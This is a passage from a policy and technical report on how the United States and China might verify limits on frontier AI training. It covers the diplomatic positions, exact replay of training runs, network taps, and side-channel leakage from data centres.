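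They accept that access exposes secrets, and call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study. They disagree with Daley mostly about how far technology can ease that conflict. Lawfare published a similar case for optimism, based on cryptographic proofs that keep the prover's data private. These proofs still require too much computation for frontier training, so for now replay would depend on guarded rooms and trusted machines. Daley's answer would apply even if the proofs became practical, because governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept and who judges ambiguous evidence.

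### Chinese views

Much of this debate takes place among Western authors. Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, offers a Chinese view that is closer to the Oxford report than to Daley. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that the usual advice to rebuild trust first and cooperate afterwards is backwards. Cold War rivals used seismic monitoring, satellites and on-site inspections before they trusted each other. Dong favours tests that third parties can repeat, tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and cryptographic proofs that reveal neither weights nor data.

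George Chen, a partner at the American advisory firm The Asia Group, takes a different view from Dong. He predicted in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built".

Dong objects to who designs the checks. American institutions write most of the safety standards for American companies' products, and Dong argues that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that protect some firms and exclude others. Beijing cannot separate a testing system built around closed American models from the interests of the companies that own them, and a Chinese pledge that no outsider can check does little to reassure Washington. A replay scheme designed in the United States and running on Nvidia's firmware would invite the same objection. Dong also expects disputes over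 where to draw red lines and where test data comes from, and concludes that verification has to be continuous, independent and jointly designed.

Chinese law may present another obstacle. Poe Zhao, an analyst and founder of the publication Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no current rule gives independent evaluators a continuing role inside a laboratory during a model's development. A foreign inspector who replayed training during the run would therefore have access that no independent Chinese evaluator has by right. American law has no such rule either, and Amodei's plan for evaluators inside laboratories is only a proposal.

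Zhao also explained why Beijing may distrust American calls to slow down. Amodei's essay called for both pacing AI development and blocking chip sales to China. When a safety proposal is also meant to preserve an American lead, Zhao expects Beijing to weigh its competitive effects along with its safety benefits. China's Foreign Ministry, asked about the essay on 14 September 2026, said that spreading threat narratives would only disrupt global AI governance. Zhao read this as a response to the essay's framing that left open China's position on any particular mechanism.

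Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, thinks the reluctance goes deeper. He writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that China may see deals like *Plan A* as a covert way to contain its rise. China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and Kimmel regards this as the closer parallel to AI. Daley's reasoning suggests the opposite, since the country that is behind should gain from monitoring the leader. The two views are compatible if China expects monitoring to come with limits that would keep it behind. Beijing might then accept a warning-only agreement more readily than a cap on training, but only if it were convinced that no cap would follow.

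### Where the US–China talks stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but no public account of the talks mentions inspecting or replaying training. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent described a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty, and that the American side kept chip export controls out of the talks. China's Commerce Ministry counted the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

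When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, the two governments agreed on the incident channel and another round of dialogue in November, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. They used different names for the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, but warned against illusions about their differences. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign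 data centres.

According to Bessent, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included this. More than a week later, neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The leaders' most concrete understanding concerns military AI, where Harack and colleagues think detailed rules would be hardest to verify. They are more hopeful about data-centre computation. Trump also said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

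Kimmel gives two reasons not to assume that such commitments will hold. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to help its companies. The pledge was unenforceable because it depended on intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Replay would avoid the first problem, because it compares numbers and does not need anyone's account of their intentions. It would not solve the second, since a prover can also decline to open the room.

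Some proposals for the dialogue avoid verification. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that each country make its own AI safer while sharing selected information about emerging threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities. Zhao similarly sees incident reports, uncontrollable agents and misuse by criminals or other non-state groups as the most practical starting points. These steps require less access than replay, but they would not show either government whether the other was keeping a promise to limit training.

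Researchers have gone further than officials. On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western authors on how the two countries might verify AI commitments. The paper examines how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims, and discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Its abstract does not mention replay or give priority to proof-based checks. It describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity, and adds that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research, testing and work with public authorities and industry.

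The paper binds neither government, but it considers how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. Replay would suit a first project because the teams could use an open model and put no secrets at risk. American and Chinese engineers could build an auditing room together and replay a few training segments. Each team would then try to work out what it could about the other's run from whatever left the room. The results would give negotiators a first measurement of how much replay exposes, a question on which Daley's doubts and the Oxford report's optimism both currently rest on judgement.

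## Can a large run be repeated exactly, and at what slowdown?

A joint American and Chinese replay exercise would only work if both teams got the same numbers from the same training step. Engineers doubt that anyone can promise this for a frontier run, because the last digits of a sum depend on the order in which the chips add the numbers. Work published in 2026 answers part of this objection. One company trained a small but complete language model in a way that lets outsiders repeat every step to the last bit, but the run was several times slower than normal. Cankaya repeated inference exactly with ordinary software and no slowdown. Other researchers gave up on identical results and accept any replay that comes close enough. None of these tests came near the scale of a frontier training run.

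### Open-1B, a run that outsiders can replay

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Donaghy and colleagues trained it on 400 billion tokens of public web pages, code and scientific text, using six servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. The run took 80,957 steps over 29.5 days. The speeds and utilisation they report imply about 4.5 × 10^21 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 5 × 10^26 in the earlier worked example.

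They also published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100th step, a hash for every step, and a program that replays any step on one machine. That machine can be an Nvidia chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor, and its result must match the original bit for bit.

Two earlier projects developed ways to verify training across different chips. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) has the trainer compute in finer precision than the model needs, round the results, and log the close rounding decisions so that a verifier with a different chip can round the same way. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) has several providers run the same job. If their results differ, a referee narrows the dispute down to one operation and recomputes only that. The referee's chip has to produce the same bits as the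 providers' chips, so the team wrote a library, RepOps, that adds numbers in the same order on any hardware. Open-1B uses RepOps for a full training run.

RepOps controls the arithmetic inside each chip. Where chips behave differently, it matches the least capable one. For example, Apple's chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so RepOps makes every chip do the same. It calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the random numbers don't depend on how a chip divides up the work.

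The single data sequence described earlier consists of numbered windows of text. In a cluster of R chips, chip r loads the windows whose number leaves a remainder of r when divided by R, so changing the number of chips changes only which chip loads which window.

Adding gradients across chips also needed new software, because the order of addition in Nvidia's standard library varies with the cluster. In Open-1B, each chip in a server adds up one slice of the gradient. The other chips send it their versions of that slice, and it adds all eight versions in a fixed order. The six servers then combine their totals in pairs: 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and 5 with 6. Next, the first two pairs combine their totals, and the third pair's total is added last.

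Even taking an average can give different results on different machines. To average six numbers, an ordinary processor divides the total by six, while Nvidia's software multiplies it by a rounded value of one sixth, and the results can differ in the last bit. Donaghy and colleagues therefore made every machine multiply by the same stored number.

### How one device replays a cluster's step

With every order fixed, a single device can do the work of the whole cluster, only more slowly. In the main phase of the run, each of the 48 chips processed six small batches per step, so the auditor's device processes 288 batches one after another. It sums the six gradients from each chip in turn, then adds the chips' totals in the same order as the server did. It combines the server totals in the same pairs as the original run, merging each pair as soon as both halves are ready, so it never has to hold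 all six server totals at once. It then updates the weights and compares their hash with the published one.

Judging by the run's speed on a single server, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a step that took the cluster 28 seconds. It would need more than two years to replay the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many independent auditors certify separate steps. An auditor who picks a step between two published checkpoints must also rebuild the state from which that step began, which could take one H100 about a day.

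The run also had some of the interruptions that engineers warn about, as engineering problems split it into seven stretches. After each restart, the chips repeated some earlier steps, and the team compared the new hashes with the original ones to confirm that the run had resumed correctly. This is good evidence that breakdowns don't by themselves prevent exact replay.

The run is weaker evidence about frontier training. It used 48 chips of one kind throughout, and the model has no mixture-of-experts layers, which caused some of the trouble DeepSeek's engineers had. All the training data were fixed in advance, so the run provides no evidence about reinforcement learning.

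### What Gensyn paid for exactness

Donaghy and colleagues compared their software with an optimised version of the same model in ordinary PyTorch. Open-1B does most of its matrix multiplication in 8-bit integers, but they also tested a repeatable version that used the same 16-bit number format as the PyTorch model. The table gives speeds in thousands of tokens per second.

| Servers | Ordinary PyTorch (16-bit) | Repeatable, 16-bit | Repeatable, 8-bit | Repeatable, 8-bit, with hashing | Slowdown of 8-bit version, without and with hashing |
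|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 23.6 | 42.1 | 40.0 | 6.8× and 7.2× |
| 2 | 534 | 46.8 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 6.5× and 7.1× |
| 4 | 923 | 91.8 | 159.7 | 132.7 | 5.8× and 7.0× |
| 6 | 1,136 | 129.1 | 217.5 | 169.4 | 5.2× and 6.7× |

Including hashing, the released run was 6.7 times slower than normal. The fivefold slowdown usually reported for this result leaves hashing out. Hashing took about six seconds per step whatever the size of the cluster, whereas ordinary PyTorch on six servers would have finished the entire step in a little over four seconds.

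Hashing is also the easiest overhead to remove. Gensyn's software copies the training state out of the chips and hashes it on the server's ordinary processor. Donaghy and colleagues plan to hash on the chips instead, which they expect to eliminate nearly all of the six seconds. Even without this change, a verifier that needed a hash only every 100 steps could spread the hashing time over those steps. But a scheme in which the prover commits to every step, which made sampling most efficient in the worked example, would depend on the faster method.

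Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B on a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, giving the slowdown as one reason. Open-1B scored lower on their benchmark average, 25.4 against 31.9.

With the same slowdown, a 100-day frontier run would take about 520 days, not counting hashing, and few developers would agree to that. However, four features of Gensyn's test make its figure a poor guide to the slowdown under an agreement, which could be higher or lower.

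The servers communicated over a slow network. As the cluster grew from one server to six, ordinary PyTorch lost about a third of its efficiency to waiting for data. The 8-bit repeatable version lost only 14% because it spent more of each step computing, so its slowdown relative to ordinary PyTorch fell from 6.8 to 5.2 times. A frontier cluster has a much faster network, which would help ordinary software most, so the slowdown there might be closer to 6.8 times.

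Gensyn's method of adding gradients between servers could also slow training more in a larger cluster. It sends the whole block of data at every stage, whereas Nvidia's method passes slices around a ring. In an isolated test, Gensyn's method took 1.13 times as long as Nvidia's with two servers and 3.54 times as long with six. Gensyn's method works in pairs, which suits eight servers better than six, so part of this gap would disappear with eight. But with 1,024 servers, each block would have to make ten hops.

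The slowdown was smaller because the run used 8-bit arithmetic. Adding integers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't matter and the chips can use their fastest circuits. In the 16-bit format, the repeatable version was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one server and 8.8 times slower on six. A developer that kept its usual number format would face these larger slowdowns with Gensyn's present software.

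Switching to 8-bit integers creates its own problems. After 400 billion tokens, the training losses of the 8-bit and 16-bit models had come to differ by about 0.2, which corresponds to a difference of roughly a fifth in the probability they gave to the correct next token. The engineers also had to fix two instabilities caused by the 8-bit arithmetic, one of which made part of the gradient grow more than a thousandfold.

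Requiring identical results on any hardware slows the run, probably more than anything else does. Nvidia's chips do most matrix multiplication in circuits called tensor cores. According to Cankaya, the order in which a tensor core adds numbers is fixed in the hardware and differs between generations of chip. Software that has to match an Apple computer bit for bit can't simply use the tensor core's order. This probably explains why Gensyn's 16-bit version reached only 3.3% of the chips' theoretical speed on one server, compared with 40.5% for PyTorch. If the verifier had the same model of chip as the prover, both could use the tensor cores.

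A less demanding kind of repeatability should therefore slow training by much less than five-fold. *ReplayAudit* supports this, reporting steps 9–11% longer when adapting models of 7 to 14 billion weights. A run with thousands of chips and a mixture-of-experts model could have sources of overhead that never arose on 48 chips, so the five-fold figure is not a forecast for such a run. The figures also come from Gensyn's own tests of its proprietary library.

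### Exact inference with ordinary software

A verifier that owns the same model of chip as the prover needs to know what the prover's software did, but it doesn't need software that behaves the same on all hardware. Cankaya tested this approach for inference and published the results in June 2026. He got identical bits from unmodified programs whenever he kept the hardware, software and batch size the same.

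The result also held for larger and less regular models. Three mixture-of-experts models, split across several chips and given inputs of about 120,000 tokens, produced identical probabilities on repeated runs. The exception was Kimi K2 Thinking, which stores its weights as 4-bit integers and so used the atomic addition described earlier.

Batch size, the one condition that keeps changing during inference, did not always affect the result. When the programs processed a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens, the other requests in the batch stopped making a difference. When they generated text, neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave the same bits, but less often as the text grew longer. Recording the batch size takes one extra number per pass through the model, which adds almost no overhead.

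Some developers have instead written software that gives the same answer for every batch size. This removes the need to record the batch size, but it also removes a way to detect false declarations. With ordinary software, a verifier who replays an output can tell whether the declared batch size was right, which helps expose requests that the prover left out. Cankaya suggests that an agreement might require providers to use software whose rounding depends on whatever the verifier wants to check.

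A verifier without the prover's chips could use Cankaya's program, which imitates Nvidia's rounding on ordinary processors. To write it, he had to reproduce the fixed order of operations inside the tensor cores and find out which of Nvidia's closed routines the chip runs for each matrix size. He also ran some of the chip's approximate functions, such as exponentials, on every possible 32-bit input and stored the results in tables, one of which takes up 4 gigabytes.

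He tested the program on Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights. For the feed-forward blocks, the layers that process each token separately, its results matched those of the A100, H100, L40 and L40S chips bit for bit. For an attention block given 4,000 tokens, it matched all 71 million intermediate values he compared. It also reproduced a full pass through the model's 36 layers. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or AMD's chips. It can also fail on very short inputs to the newer Nvidia chips, where the library sometimes uses routines that he has not worked out.

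With this approach, the prover's chips run at full speed. The verifier runs at least ten times slower, but only on the few records it replays. The method has not yet been tried on training, where most of the operations whose order varies are in the backward pass and the adding of gradients across chips.

### What developers claim about the overhead

Cankaya cites two developers who report far lower overhead than Gensyn does. Thinking Machines wrote routines that make the results of inference independent of batch size, which reduced its speed by about 20%. According to Cankaya's paraphrase of its V4 report, DeepSeek claims "negligible" overhead for making text generation independent of batch size and "minimal" overhead for its whole set of deterministic routines.

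Only DeepSeek's broader claim bears on training, because the 20% measurement and the claim about generating text both concern inference. DeepSeek's set includes the routines it rewrote for the backward pass, but DeepSeek calls the slowdown "minimal" without giving a figure, and it has some reason to understate the slowdown of its own software. Even so, DeepSeek uses deterministic training to find faults in its own work, and it would be unlikely to accept a fivefold slowdown for that. A modest slowdown is therefore plausible when the replay uses the same kind of chip as the original. Gensyn accepted its slowdown to get results that match across different chips, which DeepSeek's claim does not cover.

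### Accepting a close match

The other way to avoid the slowdown is to let the prover train normally and allow the replay to differ a little. The verifier then has to decide how much difference to accept as innocent. Before the run, Su and colleagues measure how much gradients differ between kinds of chip, and they base the limit on those differences. They sort the differences by size and set a limit at about 23 points along the list, so that small, typical and extreme differences each have to stay within bounds. A single limit on the total could miss a large change to a few weights. They compare gradients because later steps in the update, such as capping unusually large gradients, can hide a deviation in the weights.

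Tests of the method covered nine Nvidia chips and one from AMD. With limits set from 100 honest steps, the check wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 steps, which were also honest. For actual use, the limits are tripled to leave a margin. Reusing one set of tripled limits on a different dataset produced a false rejection rate of up to 1.1%, but in most other transfers the rate was 0.1% or less.

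Even these small rates matter because a verifier replays many segments. In another test with the tripled limits, none of 800 honest segments failed. By the rule for clean samples given earlier, the true rate could still be nearly 0.4%, and at that rate an audit of 300 honest segments would produce at least one false alarm about two times in three. To show from failure counts alone that such an audit has less than a 1% chance of a false alarm, the verifier would need about 90,000 honest segments without a failure, almost as many as the 100,000 steps in the worked example.

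The verifier could reduce false alarms by setting wider limits. Su and colleagues' results suggest that wider limits would still catch crude cheating. When they skipped a tenth of each batch or used an undeclared, coarser number format, the differences typically exceeded the tripled limits by a factor of a thousand or more. But dishonest runs that stay within the limits would go undetected, and wider limits leave room for more of them.

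Unlike Gensyn's overhead, the 14.3% that Su and colleagues report comes almost entirely from the computing that five auditors use to replay 5% of the segments. The provider's own chips run at normal speed. If the auditors replay only 1%, the overhead falls to 3.1%. The researchers calculated these figures from timings on a single consumer graphics card, for a run of a million very short steps.

These figures assume 2,000 steps between checkpoints. With a checkpoint at every step, the same 5% audit would bring total computing to more than 16 times that of unverified training, because the auditors would spend most of their time loading and checking files. A training step for a frontier model takes far longer to compute, so loading should take up a smaller share of the audit, but the verifier would have to measure that share.

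The number of weights being trained is also small by frontier standards. The cost estimate covers 25 million adjustable weights inside the 4-billion-weight Qwen3, and the researchers also checked honest differences with about a billion adjustable weights. They used a simple optimizer that stores no running averages, and they exclude cheating that targets the optimizer's stored values.

*SciCheck* sets its tolerance in a similar way. The verifier trains its own copy of the model and replays parts of that run to see how much the results vary. It then allows ten times the largest difference it found. The verifier divides each difference by the distance the weights moved during the segment, so a value of 0.1 means the replay ended a tenth of that distance from the recorded endpoint.

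The method rejected no honest runs for two of the three types of network tested. For the third, an image classifier, it rejected 4.4% of honest runs, partly because the routines for this type of network don't repeat exactly on graphics chips. The tolerance for that classifier ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on which run the verifier used for calibration. At 0.84, the check would accept an endpoint that was off by most of the distance the weights had moved.

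The method also accepted between 31% and 47% of runs in which the trainer had invented the last tenth. Nearly all of these were accepted because the verifier replayed only ten segments and missed the invented ones, so a larger sample would catch more. The experiments did not include a cheater who adapts to the check. Training a reference copy of a frontier model would cost as much as the run under inspection, so the calibration method of Su and colleagues is the more practical of the two.

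### The experiment that is missing

The four sets of tests measure different things, and their costs fall on different parties.

| Source | What they repeated | Largest scale | Hardware | Match required | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donaghy and colleagues | Training from scratch | 1.6 billion weights, 400 billion tokens | 48 H100 chips; replay on Nvidia, Apple or ordinary processors | Every bit | Training 5.2 times slower on six servers, or 6.7 times with hashing |
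| Cankaya | Inference | Large open models for repeat runs; 4 billion weights for imitation | Four Nvidia chips, imitated on ordinary processors | Every bit | None for the prover; at least tenfold for the verifier when imitating a chip |
| Su and colleagues | Adapting existing models | 25 million trained weights in the cost estimate, about 1 billion in one accuracy test | Nine Nvidia chips and one AMD chip | Gradients within measured limits | 14.3% extra computing when auditors replay 5% |
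| *SciCheck* | Training from scratch | 500,000 weights | One H100 | Weights within a measured tolerance, plus statistics on gradients | 1.5 to 2.3 times the computing of one retraining |

We still lack a measurement of how much a large training run slows down when its software makes it exactly repeatable on one model of chip. Gensyn measured the slowdown for exactly repeatable training, but its method was meant to work on any hardware and the test used only 48 chips. Cankaya showed that using the same chip model can make a computation repeatable without slowing it down, but only for inference. A frontier developer could measure the slowdown for training by running the same few hundred steps twice on several thousand chips, once with its normal software and once with the order of every addition fixed. The test should use a mixture-of-experts model in the developer's usual number format. If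 the worked example's pace of 1,000 steps a day is about right and the slowdown is modest, both runs together would take less than a day.

The developer should also deliberately interrupt the second run and resume it on fewer chips, since restarts are a large part of the engineers' objection. A separate team would then replay randomly chosen steps on the same chip model, using an archived copy of the software, and repeat some of them on a different chip model to measure how far the gradients drift. If the slowdown stayed under 10% and every step matched, the engineers' objection would mostly be about the work of keeping the software frozen and archived. If the run took several times as long as normal, an agreement would have to rely on close matches instead of exact ones, and the measured drift would show how wide the tolerance had to be.

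## Can training be recorded outside the chip without exposing secrets?

Even if a training step can be reproduced to the last bit, a verifier needs a record of the original that the prover could not have altered. Shavit wanted the chip's firmware to make that record, but chipmakers object to building in such a function. The proponents' main answer is to record the data passing through the cables around the chips, without changing the chips themselves. In theory this works well for inference, but training moves far more data between chips, so a verifier could record only samples of it. Replaying those samples would also put the developer's training recipe on a machine that a rival state controls.

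### Taps that send out only hashes

In Cankaya's system overview, simple devices on the cables record evidence continuously, and small samples of it are evaluated later in a guarded room. Cankaya and colleagues describe the recording part in more detail.

A network tap sits on every fibre that connects the monitored servers to the outside. Networks divide data into small packets, and the tap computes one hash for each group of packets and sends it to the verifier. The tap's circuit treats a user's prompt, a file and an engineer's login the same way, so it can be simple enough to need no software, which leaves an attacker little to exploit. The prover stores the data and a list of what each range of hashes covers.

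A prover might try to hide messages in the tapped traffic, using addressing fields whose values the sender can choose freely and the gaps between packets. A gateway device therefore overwrites those fields with random numbers, holds the packets for a few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule. Either side could hide messages in the random numbers if it chose them alone, so each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two.

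### Glass in place of a shared chip

The prover worries that the verifier's tap will send out more than hashes. The hashes leave through an optical fibre with a splitter, a second strand of glass fused to the first so that the light divides. This gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. Because the prover also has the original data, it can compute the hashes itself and compare them with the copy.

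The light could still carry a hidden signal in its timing or wavelength. To remove it, the prover's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and sends out new light at times the prover chooses. The prover could change the hashes during this step, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's device, which compares it with the original.

In this arrangement, the verifier trusts its own tap, the prover trusts its own relay, and neither has to trust the other's electronics. The only parts both must trust are optical, such as the splitters and the one-way links that stop light from travelling back. These parts contain no circuits, so inspectors can examine them under a microscope or take them to a laboratory at short notice.

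Cankaya chose this design because he thinks it is infeasible to build a chip that two rival states would both trust. Researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the dopants, the trace impurities that control how silicon conducts. This adds no components and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it. A survey by Ilhan and colleagues, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, concluded that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture is enough against a highly capable adversary.

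Cankaya also points to nuclear verification. Measuring the radiation from a warhead can confirm that the warhead is real, but may also reveal its design. Engineers therefore built "information barriers", closed systems that analyse the measurement and show only pass or fail. One of them, CIVET, ran jointly developed software on simple hardware. Another, TRIS, used custom hardware to perform a single operation on a compressed radiation spectrum. The host had to be sure that the system leaked nothing, and the inspector had to be sure that the host had not rigged it. According to Cankaya, three decades of attempts to build electronics that both sides could trust failed for anything more complex than extremely simple chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

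Someone may still build such a chip despite this history. But a machine that can replay a training step is vastly more complex than one that analyses a spectrum, so a plan that avoids the problem is safer than one that has to solve it.

### Inside the auditing environment

Cankaya's auditing environment consists of at least three small clusters in a sealed part of the prover's data centre. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. They come from different supply chains and run different software, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all. The clusters might fill three server racks in total, but replaying training would need far more.

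The verifier enters the hashes it wants to check through a one-way link, and the prover loads the matching data. Splitters feed the same inputs to every cluster. Each cluster rebuilds the original files and runs the same checks on them as Shavit's trusted cluster. A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree, and it may be just the list of hashes checked. Any disagreement starts an investigation.

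The comparison protects the prover against a verifier's cluster that tries to send out something other than the agreed result, but the agreed result can itself reveal a secret. If the verifier submitted a new test that fails any run with a learning rate above 0.0003, all three clusters would compute the same correct answer, and that answer would reveal a detail of the training recipe. Cankaya's design allows for a check that both parties have signed a program before the clusters run it. The prover would have to study every new test before signing, which limits the verifier's freedom to revisit old records with new software.

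### Training traffic is far heavier

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimated the traffic of a unit of 256 Nvidia chips. When serving users at full capacity, the unit produces about 385,000 tokens a second. At roughly 250 bytes per token, including formatting, that is less than one gigabit per second (Gb/s). In a large training run, the same unit's links to other units could carry about 205,000 Gb/s, more than 250,000 times as much.

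| Traffic of one 256-chip unit | Estimated volume | What a tap could record | Estimated equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| To and from users | under 1 Gb/s | Hashes of everything | under 0.01% of the data centre |
| To and from storage | about 3,000 Gb/s of recording capacity | Hashes of everything | under 1% in most configurations |
| To other units during training | up to about 205,000 Gb/s | A random sample | about 0.2% for a sample of 0.01% |
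| Inside a rack, over copper wires | higher still | Nothing, without the chipmaker's help | not estimated |

Drawing the guarded boundary around the heavy traffic avoids the need to record it. For inference, the boundary can enclose a few hundred chips, because a whole model fits on them. In training, chips throughout the cluster exchange gradients at every step, so the boundary may have to enclose the whole cluster. The taps would then record only the training data going in and the finished model coming out. A prover could run a second, undeclared job inside, and the taps would only make it difficult to get the results out.

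The difficulty depends on whether the verifier can replay the work exactly. If the verifier tolerates small differences when it replays the model's answers to users, the prover can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could smuggle out 40 megabits per second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Repeating inference bit for bit would largely close this channel, so a verifier has a strong reason to insist on it even at a site that mainly trains models. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway also does not restrict incoming messages, because users can type anything, so a prover could send in hidden instructions.

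The other way is to sample the links. Engineers would put a splitter on every fibre between units, and an optical switch would connect one randomly chosen fibre at a time to a recorder. The prover could not predict which transfer would be recorded, so it would have to be able to explain all of them. A 0.01% sample would be about 20 Gb/s, which one mid-range processor could handle. Cankaya estimates the cost at about $25,000 for a unit worth $12 million. Each transfer would also need a label giving the job, the training step and the part of the model, or the auditors would have to search an entire replay for a match.

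Sampling links might also reduce the computation that a replay takes. In the earlier example of a 100-day run with 100,000 steps, each step lasts 86 seconds and the run needs about 145,000 chips, or 565 units. If the recorder captures the gradient that one unit sends out before other units have added theirs, the auditors have to repeat only that unit's share of the step, which takes 256 chips 86 seconds. Three hundred such checks would take 256 chips about seven hours, while replaying 300 complete steps would take 1,000 chips 43 days.

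This is a best case. Chips usually pass on running totals, and checking a running total means repeating the work of every unit that has contributed to it. The developer might have to change how its chips exchange gradients, or the verifier might have to discard most samples. Each check would also need the model's weights from that step, and all three clusters in the auditing environment would have to run it.

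If the recorder keeps only a hash of the sampled gradient, the prover has to regenerate that gradient bit for bit, which requires training that repeats exactly. Cankaya's alternative is for the recorder to store the sampled data itself. The verifier could then accept a close match, so training would not have to repeat exactly, but pieces of the developer's gradients would sit in a device that the verifier trusts and the prover does not.

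Splitters work only on optical fibre. Inside a rack, chips often communicate over copper wires, and a tap there would need a modified switch or signal booster. That would involve the chipmakers again, and this approach was meant to avoid their objections. The gap is growing because manufacturers keep joining more chips with copper. Nvidia's racks connect 72 chips this way, and a planned system will connect 576. Cankaya thinks one such system could do the initial training of a model that counted as frontier in early 2026. Google's pods of more than 9,000 chips pose a similar problem because an entire frontier run could take place inside one pod, where a tap between pods would miss it. A verifier would then depend mostly on traffic to storage and to the outside.

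None of these designs settles how to handle runs that span several data centres. If two sites in the worked example exchanged a full gradient at every step, at two bytes per weight, they would send each other 3 terabytes every 86 seconds, or about 280 Gb/s in each direction. Taps could hash that much traffic, but the verifier could explain it only by replaying training at both sites. The cable between the sites would also run outside any guarded area, so a hidden splitter could send a copy of everything to a third, uninspected site.

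### What could leak, and how fast

Tapping the cables misses any data that leaves by another route. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys such routes. Software can make a server's memory chips act as a radio transmitter, which in one experiment sent 100,000 bits per second through a concrete wall 15 centimetres thick. Hidden devices could send signals along power cables or ultrasound through steel and cooling water.

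The defence combines metal enclosures, filters on the power cables, radio jamming and surprise inspections. A break in the water column, where the coolant falls through air into a tank, would stop sound and electrical signals from travelling along it. The goal is to make the noise much stronger than any signal the prover could send without its transmitter being found. The maximum rate of a channel is

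C = B × log₂(1 + S/N),

where C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal divided by that of the noise. To hold a band of one gigahertz to 1,000 bits per second, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal.

MIRI estimates that materials for this would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks, about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price, and would limit leakage to a few kilobits per second. A model with a trillion one-byte weights contains 8 × 10^12 bits, which would take about 250 years to leak at one kilobit per second.

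The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and nobody has built a prototype. It leaves out guards and inspections, and the author could not find out what the power filters would cost in mass production. For a model's initial training, hundreds of fibres would leave each group of racks. Receiving and re-sending the light on all of them would cost a single-digit percentage of the servers' price, so the figure of under 1% fits inference better than training.

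A larger problem is that MIRI's survey concerns a prover who smuggles data out of its own servers. A leak of a few kilobits per second does little harm in that case, because the prover needs to move a whole model or a large volume of results. In the auditing environment, the concern is that the verifier's cluster could leak the prover's secrets, some of which are short. The table assumes a recipe of 10 kilobytes, or a few pages of text, and training software of 10 megabytes.

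| Secret | Size in bits | Time to leak at 1,000 bits per second | Time to leak at 1 bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to one yes-or-no question | 1 | a thousandth of a second | 1 second |
| Training recipe | 80,000 | 80 seconds | 22 hours |
| Training software | 80 million | 22 hours | 2.5 years |
| Model with a trillion weights | 8 trillion | 250 years | 250,000 years |

Isolation strict enough to keep the weights from leaking for centuries would therefore let the recipe leak in little more than a minute. Cankaya acknowledges that even a leak of fewer than ten bits from the auditing environment could matter. He relies on the room being small enough to guard much more strictly than a whole data centre.

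Stricter guarding helps, but it may not be enough by itself. If the noise were ten billion times as strong as the signal, the one-gigahertz band would carry about one bit every seven seconds, and the recipe could still leak in six days. But the prover owns the building, so it can search for receivers as well as transmitters. It can also load a sample only during a check, wipe the memory afterwards and never let the machines leave.

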